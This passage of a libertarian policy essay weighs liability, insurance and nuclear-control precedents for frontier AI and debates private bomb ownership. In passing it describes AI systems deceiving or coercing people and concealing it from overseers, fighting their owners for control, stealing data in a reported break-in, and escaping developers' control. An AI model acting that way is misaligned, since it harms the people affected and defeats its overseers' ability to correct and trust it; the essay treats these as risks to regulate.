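The economist Robin Hanson avoids most of these problems by charging developers after an accident. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson argues that for every such catastrophe there would probably be many near misses, in which the system tried something similar and failed. If a developer had to pay heavily for near misses, it would also work harder to avoid the disaster. He proposes strict liability, which means that a victim need not prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance. The damages would be

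D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount, F is a number greater than 1, and N counts how many of eight danger signs contributed to the accident. The signs are that the system:

- was improving itself
- acted as an agent
- could do a wide range of tasks
- deceived people intentionally
- had negligent monitoring by its owner
- had undergone a great change in its values
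- fought its owner for control of itself
- stole property from others

Suppose M and H are each $10 million and F is 3. A harm with none of the signs would cost the developer $20 million. A court looking at the Hugging Face break-in might find three signs, because the systems were agents, OpenAI monitored them badly, and they took another company's data. OpenAI would then owe $540 million. A harm with all eight signs would cost the developer about $131 billion.

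Hanson worries less than many people about near-term AI doom, and he wants a liability rule that imposes little burden if the danger is small and helps a lot if it is large. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with him about the danger, said of the proposal, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

Weil reaches a similar rule through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. In an example from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces 100 people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million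 in punitive damages.

That award is large enough only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to give the developer the same incentive, and that is about the most insurers could cover. American courts would also resist it, as Weil acknowledges, because they usually require malice or recklessness and dislike punitive awards that far exceed the harm, here by a ratio of 200 to 1.

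A libertarian might also ask why 100 people should collect $2 billion for a danger that everyone faced. Hanson later added that most of the damages should go to a much wider group than the victims. Nozick's discussion of pollution offers a model for paying such a group. When a polluter does a few cents' worth of harm to each of millions of people, no one has enough at stake to sue, so Nozick suggests letting a law firm sue for the whole public and pass on the money to those who claim it.

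These rules depend on accidents that serve as warnings. If a dangerous system did nothing wrong until it was able to kill everyone, nobody would have a near miss to sue over. Weil concedes this and also acknowledges, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks precautions against the two usually overlap, and cites the weakened safeguards and failed containment in the Hugging Face break-in. Critics are less hopeful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that it may be hard to find small harms that reliably accompany the uninsurable ones, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw a discouraging lesson from cyber insurance.

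Other proposals aim to ensure that someone can pay. One published in Lawfare would have all frontier AI firms jointly cover any damage beyond the means of the firm that caused it. This would give each firm an interest in its rivals' safety, but it would also make firms pay for accidents they had no part in, so a libertarian could accept it only among firms that had agreed to it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would make the government the insurer of last resort and use the fees it collected for safety research. It concedes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers and void contracts that force others to cover the developers' losses. Libertarians would probably resist the second part as interference with free contracts, although the victims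 of an AI disaster would not have been parties to those contracts.

### Is an unpayable premium a ban?

Weil would have lawmakers require developers to carry more insurance as a system's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself couldn't release the system. If a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, Weil writes, "that is the system working."

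For that company, the effect is the same as a ban. Nozick also treats the two together, since a rule against risky acts that are "financially uncovered" and a rule against acts that are too dangerous both restrict people who might never have harmed anyone. The state therefore needs to justify both by showing that imposing the risk violates other people's rights, even if it calls the first rule a price.

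The insurance rule still has advantages for a libertarian. A developer can regain permission by making its system safer or by producing better evidence, and no official has to choose which of several firms may continue. One blogger, in a reply to Hanson also titled *Foom Liability* (2023), at first thought the idea was "a near total ban on AGI" (AI with general abilities like a human's), but came to prefer it to a pause or a ban. He would require the most ambitious developers to have cover for $10 billion to $100 billion. Assuming an international agreement, he gave a 5 percent chance that the rule would become a permanent ban, 55 percent that it would become a leaky one, 20 percent that it would have little effect, 10 percent that it would cause a short, useful delay, and 10 percent that it would leave the market to a few big firms. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much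 the rule's effect depends on enforcement.

The reason a premium is unaffordable also matters. If insurers have good evidence that a system is likely to kill people, the state could forbid it directly. If they refuse to cover it because they cannot estimate the risk, the insurance requirement would shut down a firm that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

The opposite mistake is to assume that developers may impose a risk as long as they can pay the premium for it. By the reader's calculation, the premium for a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 would be about $162 per person per year, which a very rich industry might one day be able to afford. But if running such a risk violates people's rights, the state should not accept the money on behalf of those who would refuse it.

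## On what grounds do libertarians accept controls on nuclear weapons?

Many libertarians would ban private nuclear weapons even if the owner had not hurt anybody, although they oppose most gun controls. They usually argue that keeping such a weapon is itself a kind of aggression, and rarely defend the ban as an emergency exception to rights. If keeping the weapon is aggression, a minimal state could take it away as part of its ordinary protective function. But libertarians disagree about what makes a nuclear weapon different from a gun, so they would not all ban the same things.

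### Weapons that nobody can aim

Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, starts from the non-aggression principle, which he takes to be absolute. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may fight him off and chase him. But Jones may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch Smith, because the people in it are innocent. Doing so would make him at least as much a criminal as Smith.

Conservatives of the time argued that nuclear weapons differ from older ones only in degree. Rothbard answers that a difference in degree is very large when it is measured in human lives, and that nuclear weapons also differ in kind. An archer can choose to shoot only at a criminal, but a nuclear explosion kills everyone nearby. He concludes that using the bomb, or threatening to use it, is a crime whatever the cause. His only exception is the very unlikely case of a vast area inhabited entirely by criminals.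 He says the same about ordinary bombs dropped from aircraft. Many minarchists would find this much harder to accept, since most modern air forces depend on such bombs.

Rothbard concludes that the "very existence" of nuclear weapons must be condemned. This goes further than his argument about aim, because even if nobody could rightly use a bomb, it doesn't follow that owning one wrongs anyone. Rothbard answers the old saying that only the will to use weapons matters, not the weapons themselves, by pointing out that nuclear weapons have no innocent use. That is a good reason to think nobody needs one. But he also held that people may use force only against a direct and immediate threat. A bomb locked in a cellar may not be such a threat, so libertarians still had to explain why the neighbors may take it.

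### Block and Block's test

If a man may own a pistol, it is hard to see why he may not own a rifle, then a machine gun, a bazooka, a tank, a fighter jet and finally a nuclear bomb. In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Walter Block (the anarcho-capitalist from Caplan's Martian example) and Matthew Block (2000) look for a principled place to stop. They argue that a person may own a weapon if he could use it purely in defense, harming only the people he aims it at. If it would inevitably harm innocent people too, others may ban it. Of the weapons listed, only the nuclear bomb fails this test.

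The test doesn't require perfect accuracy. Some "smart" missiles have missed badly in war, and even a knife or a baseball bat can hit the wrong person. Block and Block think a weapon passes if its owner can aim it in principle, so a missile that always lands at random would fail.

Block and Block find a problem with their own rule. Someone could use a hydrogen bomb to blow up a meteor heading for Earth, or to kill hostile aliens on a distant planet, without harming anyone innocent. Such a bomb has a defensive use, so the test seems to permit it. Block and Block take the example seriously because they want libertarian principles to hold in every possible universe. They reply that a bomb is defensive only if its owner can launch it into space. Rockets cost billions of dollars, so few people would qualify, though they concede that cheap rockets might one day bring the problem back. The rule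 would also apparently let a billionaire with a rocket store his warheads in a city, which is odd because it is meant to protect the people who live there.

Their general principle is that the more densely people live, the less powerful their weapons may be. If 1,000 people lived on Jupiter, evenly spaced, each could keep an atom bomb in his basement. Each would have about 61 million square kilometers to himself, which is more than Europe and Asia combined, so the blast and fallout could stay on his own land. In a world as crowded as a phone booth, by contrast, even a pistol would be bound to hit innocent people, and others could ban it. Block and Block draw this relation as a downward-sloping curve. If anyone could measure both quantities, they suggest, the curve would follow

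power of the strongest permissible weapon × population density = a constant

so doubling the density would halve the permissible power. They don't claim that anyone can measure these things. They doubt that a person could keep an ordinary atom bomb even in the Sahara or Antarctica, since the fallout would reach somebody, but they would allow a "clean" one there. In a note they also accept a very small nuclear weapon in a desert or underground, provided it violates nobody's rights. So they don't object to nuclear weapons as such.

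If a collector said he wanted a hydrogen bomb only to look at, Block and Block would let him keep an empty casing but not a live bomb, because nobody could confine the harm a live bomb would do.

But nobody could confine the harm from an exploding nuclear power plant either, and Block and Block consider the plant legitimate because it isn't a weapon. A ban on everything whose worst accident might hurt outsiders would also cover airplanes, laboratories that study deadly viruses, and baseball stadiums without roofs. Their conclusion is sensible, but it makes legitimacy depend on what people use an object for rather than on what the object can do. Radiation from the plant would harm people just as much even though the engineers only wanted to make electricity. The same exemption would cover any dangerous technology that nobody builds as a weapon.

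A ban on nuclear weapons must also define when a collection of parts becomes a bomb. If the trigger is a millimeter from the rest of the device, a sneeze might set it off, but even a mile of separation won't stop a determined killer. A law that banned the ingredients would outlaw stocks of copper and zinc as well as uranium. Block and Block admit that they have no exact answer and leave the matter to the "reasonable man," the ordinary sensible person whose judgment courts use as a standard. Governments instead license nuclear materials under much more detailed rules.

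### Does owning a bomb wrong anyone?

In *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2021), two other libertarians, the economist Tate Fegley and the philosopher Łukasz Dominiak, reject the test because it ignores who owns the land. Block and Block seem to decide whether people in a packed nightclub may carry pistols by how closely they are standing. Fegley and Dominiak say that the club's owner decides, and that anyone who dislikes his rules can go elsewhere.

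Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, maintains that possessing a nuclear weapon violates rights in itself. In reply to an analogy with a club, he says he is concerned with the neighbors rather than the people inside. If the club's music keeps the neighbors awake at four in the morning, the owner can't settle the matter by pointing to his own rules. He adds that his Jupiter example did assume property in land, since each settler would own an enormous estate and keep the bomb at its center.

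In *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2025) use Rothbard's example of an airport on empty land. The airport acquires the right to make a certain amount of noise, and people who later build houses nearby can't sue over it. By the same reasoning, a man who settled a remote planet and displayed an atom bomb in his home would not have to disarm when someone moved in next door. He could even found a city within range of the bomb, and if everyone who came knew about the bomb, they would have no complaint, however crowded the city became.

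The example shows that density matters only as a proxy for whether people who never agreed to the danger live within range. But that helps Block more than his critics, because the residents of any real city were there before the bomb, which makes its owner the newcomer. Even in the imagined city, children would be born who had agreed to nothing. Fegley and Dominiak would leave weapons to agreements between landowners, so that people who like guns could live apart from people who don't. Block asks what happens if a community keeps its atom bomb a foot from its neighbors' border. Fegley and Dominiak answer that it depends on the rules of whoever settled the land first, which leaves people across the border without protection if their ancestors never thought to make a rule about bombs.

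All this assumes that possessing a bomb can wrong the people nearby before it goes off, and Fegley and Dominiak deny that as well. They argue that only acts can violate rights, and that possession is a relation between a person, a thing and everyone else, not an act. On their view, laws against possession actually punish people for acquiring the thing or for failing to get rid of it. They argue that acquiring it need not threaten anybody, since a person can do it in secret, just as a man who says in an empty house that he will beat up Block and Block hasn't threatened them.

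Block responds that a kidnapper whose victim is already in the basement is surely still committing a crime, even though he need not do anything more than keep him there. Fegley and Dominiak reply that the act of kidnapping ended when the door closed, and that only its effects continue. Otherwise, they argue, the kidnapper would still be acting while he slept, and even after he died.

Even if they are right about the meaning of "act," the man in the basement still has a right to leave, so his friends may break down the door while the kidnapper sleeps or after he dies. Whether keeping him there counts as an act matters much more for punishing the kidnapper than for rescuing the victim. Nozick makes the same distinction with his example of a man falling down a well, who does nothing at all but whom the man at the bottom may still stop. So the neighbors need to show that the bomb endangers them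 in a way that allows defense, not that owning it is an act.

Fegley and Dominiak insist that force counts as self-defense only if an attack is imminent. In their example, a man has beaten his wife and will very likely do it again. They hold that she can't claim self-defense if she kills him in his sleep, because he isn't attacking her. Block thinks killing him would be justified if she had no other way to stop the beatings. He also says that a live atom bomb in a city basement is a clear and present danger to everyone around it. His critics reply that he is assuming what he has to prove.

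Block is wrong to call the danger from an atom bomb "imminent", because it may never materialize. Governments have kept thousands of warheads for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. But the reason for requiring an imminent attack is that people can usually wait until one begins and then defend themselves, and nobody within range of an atom bomb could do that. The neighbors could move away, but they would have to abandon homes they owned before the bomb arrived. Block would do better to argue that the bomb takes away its neighbors' chance to defend themselves, though he would still have to say how likely the explosion has to be.

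### Whose fear counts?

In their original paper, Block and Block also argue from how dangerous the bomb looks to the neighbors. If a man runs at you with a raised knife, yelling "Kill!", you may shoot him, even if he turns out to be an actor rehearsing with a rubber knife. By analogy, the collector's assurance that his bomb is only an ornament matters less than what his neighbors reasonably believe about it.

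Fegley and Dominiak think the analogy fails because the actor had done nothing to forfeit his right to life. Shooting him would be a reasonable mistake, which might excuse the killer but couldn't make the killing right. Block and Block can't excuse the killer, since they hold people strictly liable for the harm they do. The argument also applies to ordinary guns. Fegley and Dominiak imagine a woman called Karen who is terrified of her neighbor's semiautomatic rifle, and who would be entitled to have it taken away if fear were enough.

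Block answers that the rifle's owner can aim at criminals alone, whereas the bomb would kill everyone for miles around. That difference is real, but it is his original test again and doesn't depend on how anybody feels. Because that test is enough to distinguish the two weapons, he would lose little by dropping the appeal to the neighbors' feelings, which he and his co-author offered only as a second choice to the judgment of a reasonable person. Karen's fear would then matter only if a reasonable person would share it.

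Fegley and Dominiak also point out an inconsistency in Block's position. He has long defended blackmail on the ground that two legal acts can't combine into an illegal one, since people may ask for money and may also gossip. But he thinks that living on Earth is legal and that owning an atom bomb on Jupiter is legal, while owning one and living on Earth at the same time is a crime. This is awkward for Block, but it doesn't help the owner of the bomb, since Fegley and Dominiak themselves reject the general rule. The rule would also make drunk driving legal, because drinking and driving are each legal.

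### Bobby's bomb

The philosopher Christopher Freiman thinks the whole rights-based approach is a mistake. His post *A Dissenting View on Guns*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes Bobby, a brilliant scientist who builds a working atomic bomb in his garage and hangs it over the fireplace as a trophy. Bobby accepts the non-aggression principle and plans to hurt nobody. Freiman takes it as obvious that Bobby may not keep the bomb, because the risk to others is too great.

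He then goes through three arguments that libertarians commonly make for guns and finds that each defends the bomb as well:

- Taking away a gun deprives its owner of a means of self-defense. But Bobby could put up a sign warning burglars that he will detonate the bomb, and wait out the explosion in a shelter.
- A gun is private property. Bobby justly acquired the materials and built the bomb with his own labor, so it is his property too.
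- An armed public can resist a tyrannical government. An atomic bomb would deter a tyrant at least as well as a handgun.

Freiman concludes that people should settle the question of gun control by comparing costs and benefits, for example by finding out whether widespread gun ownership raises or lowers the rate of violent death. He takes no position on whether governments should control guns.

Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* argues from Rothbard's view that every human right is at bottom a property right. A man who falsely shouts "Fire!" in a theater has no free-speech defense, because he has broken his agreement with the theater's owner. Most landlords would likewise refuse to let a tenant store a nuclear weapon. A homeowner has no landlord, but he may not impose burdens on neighbors who were there first, any more than a new airport may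 deafen an existing suburb. To keep a nuclear weapon, he would have to live so far from anyone that an accident couldn't reach them, or buy the consent of everybody within range. A single refusal would stop him, as it would under Soares's scheme for paying people to bear the risk of extinction.

This reply shows that a theory of rights can treat guns and bombs differently. But it takes the size of the risk from Freiman and then treats risk as a kind of trespass, like noise. Airport noise reaches the neighbors' land, whereas nothing crosses Bobby's fence unless the bomb goes off. Rothbard would have found that difference important, given how he criticized Nozick for allowing force against risky activities. If risk counts as trespass, a loaded pistol in the next apartment is a trespass too, though a tiny one. The theory then needs a threshold, which Nozick looked for and couldn't find.

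Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, takes a position between Freiman and his critics. He thinks people have a right to own guns, but that large enough harms could override it. To justify a ban, the harms would have to be at least several times greater than the benefits, and he believes private guns probably do more good than harm. A ban on Bobby's bomb would easily meet this standard, because the bomb does little for Bobby and might destroy a city. Rights still make a difference on this view, since a ban that saved only slightly more lives than it took would not be justified. But they give way when the stakes are high, which Nozick's side constraints generally don't.

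### Would more bombs make people safer?

Some libertarians reject the premise that nuclear weapons have no defensive use. In *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter in the anarcho-capitalist Hans-Hermann Hoppe's collection *The Myth of National Defense*, the economist Bertrand Lemennicier asks whether the world is better off if a few states keep a monopoly on the bomb or if it spreads. The Mises Institute distributes the book but also published an attack on the chapter, Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons*, which nominates it as the stupidest libertarian article ever written.

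According to this critic, Lemennicier treats all weapons, "small or large," as legitimate means of self-defense. He compares the nuclear states to a cartel, which tends to break down because each member gains by cheating. He argues that more countries will need bombs as they get cheaper, and he welcomes this because he thinks a country that can destroy its attacker is unlikely to be attacked. He credits the "terror equilibrium" with keeping the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and he notes that the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when nobody could strike back. He puts the chance of nuclear weapons being used below 0.45 percent. In his mathematical model, the frequency of nuclear war approaches zero as the number of nuclear-armed countries approaches infinity.

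The critic accuses him of ignoring disarmament, a third possibility besides monopoly and proliferation, and of forgetting Rothbard's point that nobody can aim a nuclear weapon at the guilty alone. The most original objection concerns the estimate of 0.45 percent. The critic argues that an armed robber uses his gun when he points it at the cashier, even if he never fires, and that governments have likewise been using nuclear weapons almost constantly since they built them, because the weapons hold whole populations under threat. On this view, deterrence is itself a form of aggression.

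Lemennicier's estimate isn't reassuring even if it is right. A single warhead might kill millions of people, and a 0.45 percent chance of killing one million amounts to 4,500 expected deaths. His model also seems to concern wars that governments choose to fight, but a missile can be launched by mistake. If each nuclear-armed country had a 0.1 percent chance per year of launching one by accident, the chance that at least one of today's nine would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9 percent. With 100 countries, it would be about 9.5 percent, and it would approach certainty as the number grew. The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, but any fixed chance above zero gives the same pattern. Spreading the bomb therefore makes accidents more likely, even if it makes deliberate attacks rarer.

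Libertarians at the Mises Institute remain divided over nuclear deterrence. Mises Wire's *The Economics of Nuclear Weapons* places the weapons' strategic value "almost totally on the side of defense." The institute's *If America Splits Up, What Happens to the Nukes?* cites Lemennicier with approval and credits deterrence, rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for the fact that newer nuclear states have not fought a nuclear war. Another Mises Wire article argues that deterrence doesn't work against a nuclear first strike, because a country that has already been hit has neither a moral nor a selfish reason to retaliate. That argument assumes attackers can count on their victims to reason so calmly, and few governments would risk their capital city on that assumption.

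### What each ground forbids

The debate contains three grounds for controlling nuclear weapons, which lead to the same conclusion in some cases but not in others. Rothbard, Block and Block object to the weapons' indiscriminate effect, the critic of Lemennicier to the standing threat they pose, and Freiman to the unacceptable risk. In the table, the column on indiscriminate effect follows Block and Block's test, which is more lenient than Rothbard's outright condemnation.

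| May the owner keep it? | Indiscriminate effect | Standing threat | Unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobby's trophy, in a city | No | Yes, if he threatens nobody | No |
| A terrorist's secret bomb, in a city | No | Yes, until he reveals it | No |
| A small, "clean" bomb in an empty desert | Yes | Yes, if he threatens nobody | Probably |
| A nuclear power plant | Yes | Yes | Only if it is safe enough |
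| A government's missiles, aimed at foreign cities | No | No | Depends on how they change the total risk |

The argument from threats has a serious weakness when a terrorist keeps his bomb secret. He frightens nobody until he makes his demands, and by then the police may be too late. A supporter could add that he is already preparing a murder, which Nozick also lets others forbid, but the police would then be acting on his plans instead of on a threat. The argument works much better against governments, because an arsenal deters only if other countries know about it.

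Defenders of deterrence can reply that conditional threats are an ordinary part of self-defense, as when a householder warns that he will shoot anyone who breaks in. But the householder threatens only the burglar, while a government that promises to destroy an enemy's cities threatens millions of people who have no part in the attack, including children. Promising never to strike first doesn't remove this objection, since the government would still be threatening to kill those people for what their rulers did. The threat would be easier to defend if the missiles could reach only warships at sea or troops in a desert.

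The argument from indiscriminate effect applies just as strongly to most state arsenals. Block and Block say in a note that pure libertarianism recognizes no difference between governments and private owners, but they don't pursue the point. Rothbard does, and adds that because there is no defense against nuclear weapons, a state can't perform any defensive function as long as they exist. He calls nuclear disarmament the highest political good.

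Minarchists can't easily avoid this problem by saying that defense is the state's job. On Nozick's account, the state has only the rights that individuals hand over to it. If nobody may keep a bomb because its effects are indiscriminate, nobody has a right to keep one to hand over to the state. A minarchist who wants to disarm Bobby but not his own government therefore has to rely on the argument from risk.

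The argument from risk can distinguish a government's warheads from Bobby's. A government can guard its warheads, require several people to agree before anyone fires one, and perhaps prevent an invasion by having them, while Bobby keeps his on a mantelpiece. But the government's arsenal must actually be safer, and libertarians don't usually take a government's word for such things. *Nuclear Deterrence Melts Down*, an article from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, lists six kinds of problems with deterrence, including imperfect command and control, instability, and doubts about whether deterrence kept the peace. The United States alone has thousands of warheads. If a one-in-a-million chance of an accident is too much for Bobby's neighbors, someone has to show that the combined danger from all those warheads is lower, or that they prevent something worse.

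The argument from risk would also let a state close an unsafe reactor or a careless virus laboratory, which Block and Block would leave alone because neither is a weapon. This broader scope makes the argument more useful to people worried about accidents, but it also gives those who fear the state more reason to worry, since nearly everything carries some risk.

Rothbard's remedy is less strict than his premises. He wants the public to press all states to agree to general disarmament, which suggests that they would disarm together. But if keeping nuclear weapons is a crime, each government ought to give them up at once, just as a gangster ought to stop threatening shopkeepers even if rival gangs carry on. Most minarchists would hesitate to disarm alone while a hostile government kept its missiles, and they can explain their hesitation only by considering what those missiles might do. This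 argument from risk can support keeping a bomb as well as giving it up.

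## Do controls on nuclear materials fit frontier AI?

American law controls nuclear bombs, the materials that go into them, the power plants that use similar materials, and information about how the weapons work. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often point out that hardly anyone defends a private right to own a bomb, but a libertarian can accept the ban on bombs and still object to how the government regulates power plants. The comparison therefore depends on which of these controls a proposed AI law resembles.

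### Bombs and their ingredients

Federal law, as printed in GovInfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids anyone to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon, except as part of the government's own weapons program. Possession is illegal even if the owner never meant to hurt anyone. The present ban dates from 1954, and in 2004 Congress extended it to conduct outside the United States and added receiving a bomb, using one, and threatening to use one. Fegley and Dominiak's objection that possession is not an act makes little difference here, since a person can hardly get a bomb without making, acquiring or receiving it, and the law forbids those acts too.

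The first controls on materials were much more drastic. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Anyone who already had some, or who lawfully produced some in private research, lost title to it and received compensation. Only the Commission could own plants that produced these materials, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could supply researchers and hospitals, but never with enough to build a weapon. The rules for natural uranium were lighter. Once it had left the ground, a person needed a license to transfer it, unless the Commission considered the quantity unimportant.

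Someone who accepts the ban on bombs can still object to government ownership of nuclear materials, since licensing could keep bombs out of private hands while leaving the materials with their owners. The United States eventually moved to that arrangement. From 1954, private firms could run reactors under license, although the government still owned the fuel. On August 26, 1964, President Johnson signed a law ending the ownership requirement, which he called "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964). Section 20 of that law, the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), kept the government's power to regulate the materials, while another section, quoted on GovInfo, gave up the title it had held since the 1940s.

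A private firm may therefore own plutonium today, but the current rule, also on GovInfo, requires a license to own, possess or transfer it. The law also bars anyone, including the government, from using material from licensed civil plants in nuclear explosives, according to PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Washington has controlled these materials for more than sixty years without being their only lawful owner. Libertarians who fear that the government will nationalize AI can cite this history as evidence that even material as dangerous as plutonium doesn't require government ownership.

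Controls on materials are harder for a minarchist to justify than the ban on finished bombs. Plutonium in a well-built vault kills nobody until somebody decides to make a weapon from it, and Nozick's principle protects acts that are harmless without a further wrong decision. The best argument for requiring a license is practical. Getting the material is the hardest part of making a bomb, so police who wait until someone starts assembling one may have very little time. A license also burdens honest users fairly little, because few people have any use for plutonium. That burden matters more for AI, where nearly everybody is an honest user.

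### Power plants and the liability cap

Congress has also required a federal license for civil reactors since 1954. Many libertarians agree with the government only up to this point. The usual complaint is that officials get blamed for an accident but not for a plant that nobody builds, so they have a reason to ask for one more study or safety system, whatever it costs. Their caution can leave people burning coal, which is more dangerous. The builder also has to satisfy the agency before he has harmed anyone.

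Libertarians also object to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Reactor owners buy the private insurance available, and if an accident costs more than that covers, they all contribute to a common pool. Together, the insurance and the pool now provide roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do for the victims. Critics, including writers for the Cato Institute, call the cap a subsidy because it makes the public carry part of a risk that the owners would otherwise have to insure. Defenders reply that the pool gives victims a more reliable source of money than a bankrupt utility would, and that few companies would have built reactors without the cap. A libertarian may take the second reply as an admission that investors would not accept the full risk themselves, and ask why people living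 near reactors should bear it for them.

The Price-Anderson pool closely resembles the plan in Lawfare to make all frontier AI firms jointly cover damage that one of them can't pay for, but Price-Anderson caps liability. A $16 billion pool would cover about 0.3 percent of the damage from the $5 trillion cyberattack in Ball's example.

Someone who would ban private bombs can therefore reject reactor licensing and ask for full liability instead. How easily he can do this depends on why he would ban the bomb. Block and Block's test makes it easy because it exempts reactors. If he relies on risk, he can still insist that the state show the danger first. Nozick's rule about checking from the best feasible position would require the owner to make sure the reactor's containment works before starting it, since he knows what would happen if it didn't, but not necessarily to wait years for an official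 to agree.

### The hydrogen bomb article

American law also controls what people may publish about nuclear weapons. The 1946 act restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons unless the government decided to release them, and the 1954 version kept a similar rule. As the press lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979), the government doesn't have to show that it ever classified the information or that anyone leaked it. If a private citizen works out a bomb design from library books, his notes are restricted as soon as he writes them.

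In March 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on March 9 and granted an injunction after a hearing on March 26. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he relied partly on a sworn statement by the physicist Hans Bethe that the article contained design concepts that were not in the public literature. Judge Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but he found that it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends.

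The judge decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk." Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but people can later repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly letting it publish might lead to a thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo.

The secret lasted only a few months. According to the court's second opinion in the case, the magazine asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then published a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also disclosed the secret. The government gave up, an appeals court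 lifted the injunction, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

A strict minarchist cannot use Judge Warren's reasoning. He ranked rights against each other and put life first, arguing that nobody can speak freely unless he is alive. Volokh, who also weighs rights, might follow him, but Nozick's side constraints are meant to stop officials from making this kind of trade. Morland's article was also harmless unless a foreign government decided to build a hydrogen bomb and then use it. He therefore resembles the man who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, which Nozick's principle, as first stated, would allow. The disparity of risk has the same defect as averaging forecasts of extinction, since a frightening enough possibility nearly always outweighs everything else. So one can want Bobby disarmed and still think *The Progressive* should have won its case.

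### Chips, training runs, weights and methods

Frontier AI has rough counterparts to the things these controls cover. Developers train a system on thousands of specialized chips, in a computation called a training run. The run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can use the system. Researchers publish much of the knowledge of how to train these systems.

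Chips are most like the equipment for enriching uranium, because they are scarce, hard to make and reusable. But an enrichment plant only enriches uranium, whereas the chips in an AI data center can also be used to forecast the weather or help design a drug. If a minarchist wanted any control on chips, the 1946 rule for natural uranium, which exempted small quantities, would be a better model than the rule for plutonium. A household's graphics card would be exempt, and the owner of a very large cluster might have to report it.

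Some AI laws regulate training runs much as Congress regulated plutonium production in 1946, when it let private researchers run facilities too small to make a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The line is much harder to draw for AI. Physics sets the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, and that minimum doesn't fall every year. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year. His estimate concerns the cost of using AI systems, but if the computation needed for training fell at the same rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²³ in three years, a thousandth of the legal threshold. The government could keep lowering the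 threshold, but the law would eventually cover universities and small firms. Developers also can't say in advance exactly what a training run will produce, whereas a chemist knows what is in a barrel of enriched uranium.

A thief would want a frontier model's weights as he would want plutonium from a storage vault. An inventory can show that plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. To license possession of published weights, the state would have to search private computers. A control on weights therefore has to apply before the developer publishes them or someone steals them.

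Methods correspond to restricted data, where the nuclear precedent is weakest. A "born classified" rule for AI would cover even the ideas of a mathematician who had never worked for a laboratory or the government. Judge Warren thought the bomb article dangerous only to the extent that it helped countries with a large industry. Training methods are similarly of little use without a great many chips. Weights are different because the developer has already done the industrial part of the work. Someone who obtains them needs only enough computing power to run the system, and can rent it.

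The table compares the nuclear objects with the AI ones. The entries are rough judgments, and "further decision" means a person's later choice to do harm.

| Object | Indiscriminate effect? | Peaceful uses | Can outsiders detect it? | Easy to copy? | Does harm need a further decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Yes | Almost none | Hard to hide its production, easier to hide the bomb | No | Usually, apart from accidents |
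| Plutonium or enriched uranium | Only in a bomb or an accident | Reactor fuel, research | Often | No | Usually, apart from accidents |
| Civil reactor | Only in a severe accident | Nearly all | Yes | No | No, since the danger is an accident |
| Weapon design data | No | Some | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips | No | Nearly all | Large clusters only | No | Yes |
| Large training run | Only if developers lose control | Nearly all | Often, from the data center | Costly, but cheaper each year | For misuse, but not for loss of control |
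| Model weights | Depends on what someone does with them | Nearly all | Hardly, once they are out | Yes | For misuse, but not for loss of control |
| Published AI methods | No | Nearly all | Already public | Yes | Yes |

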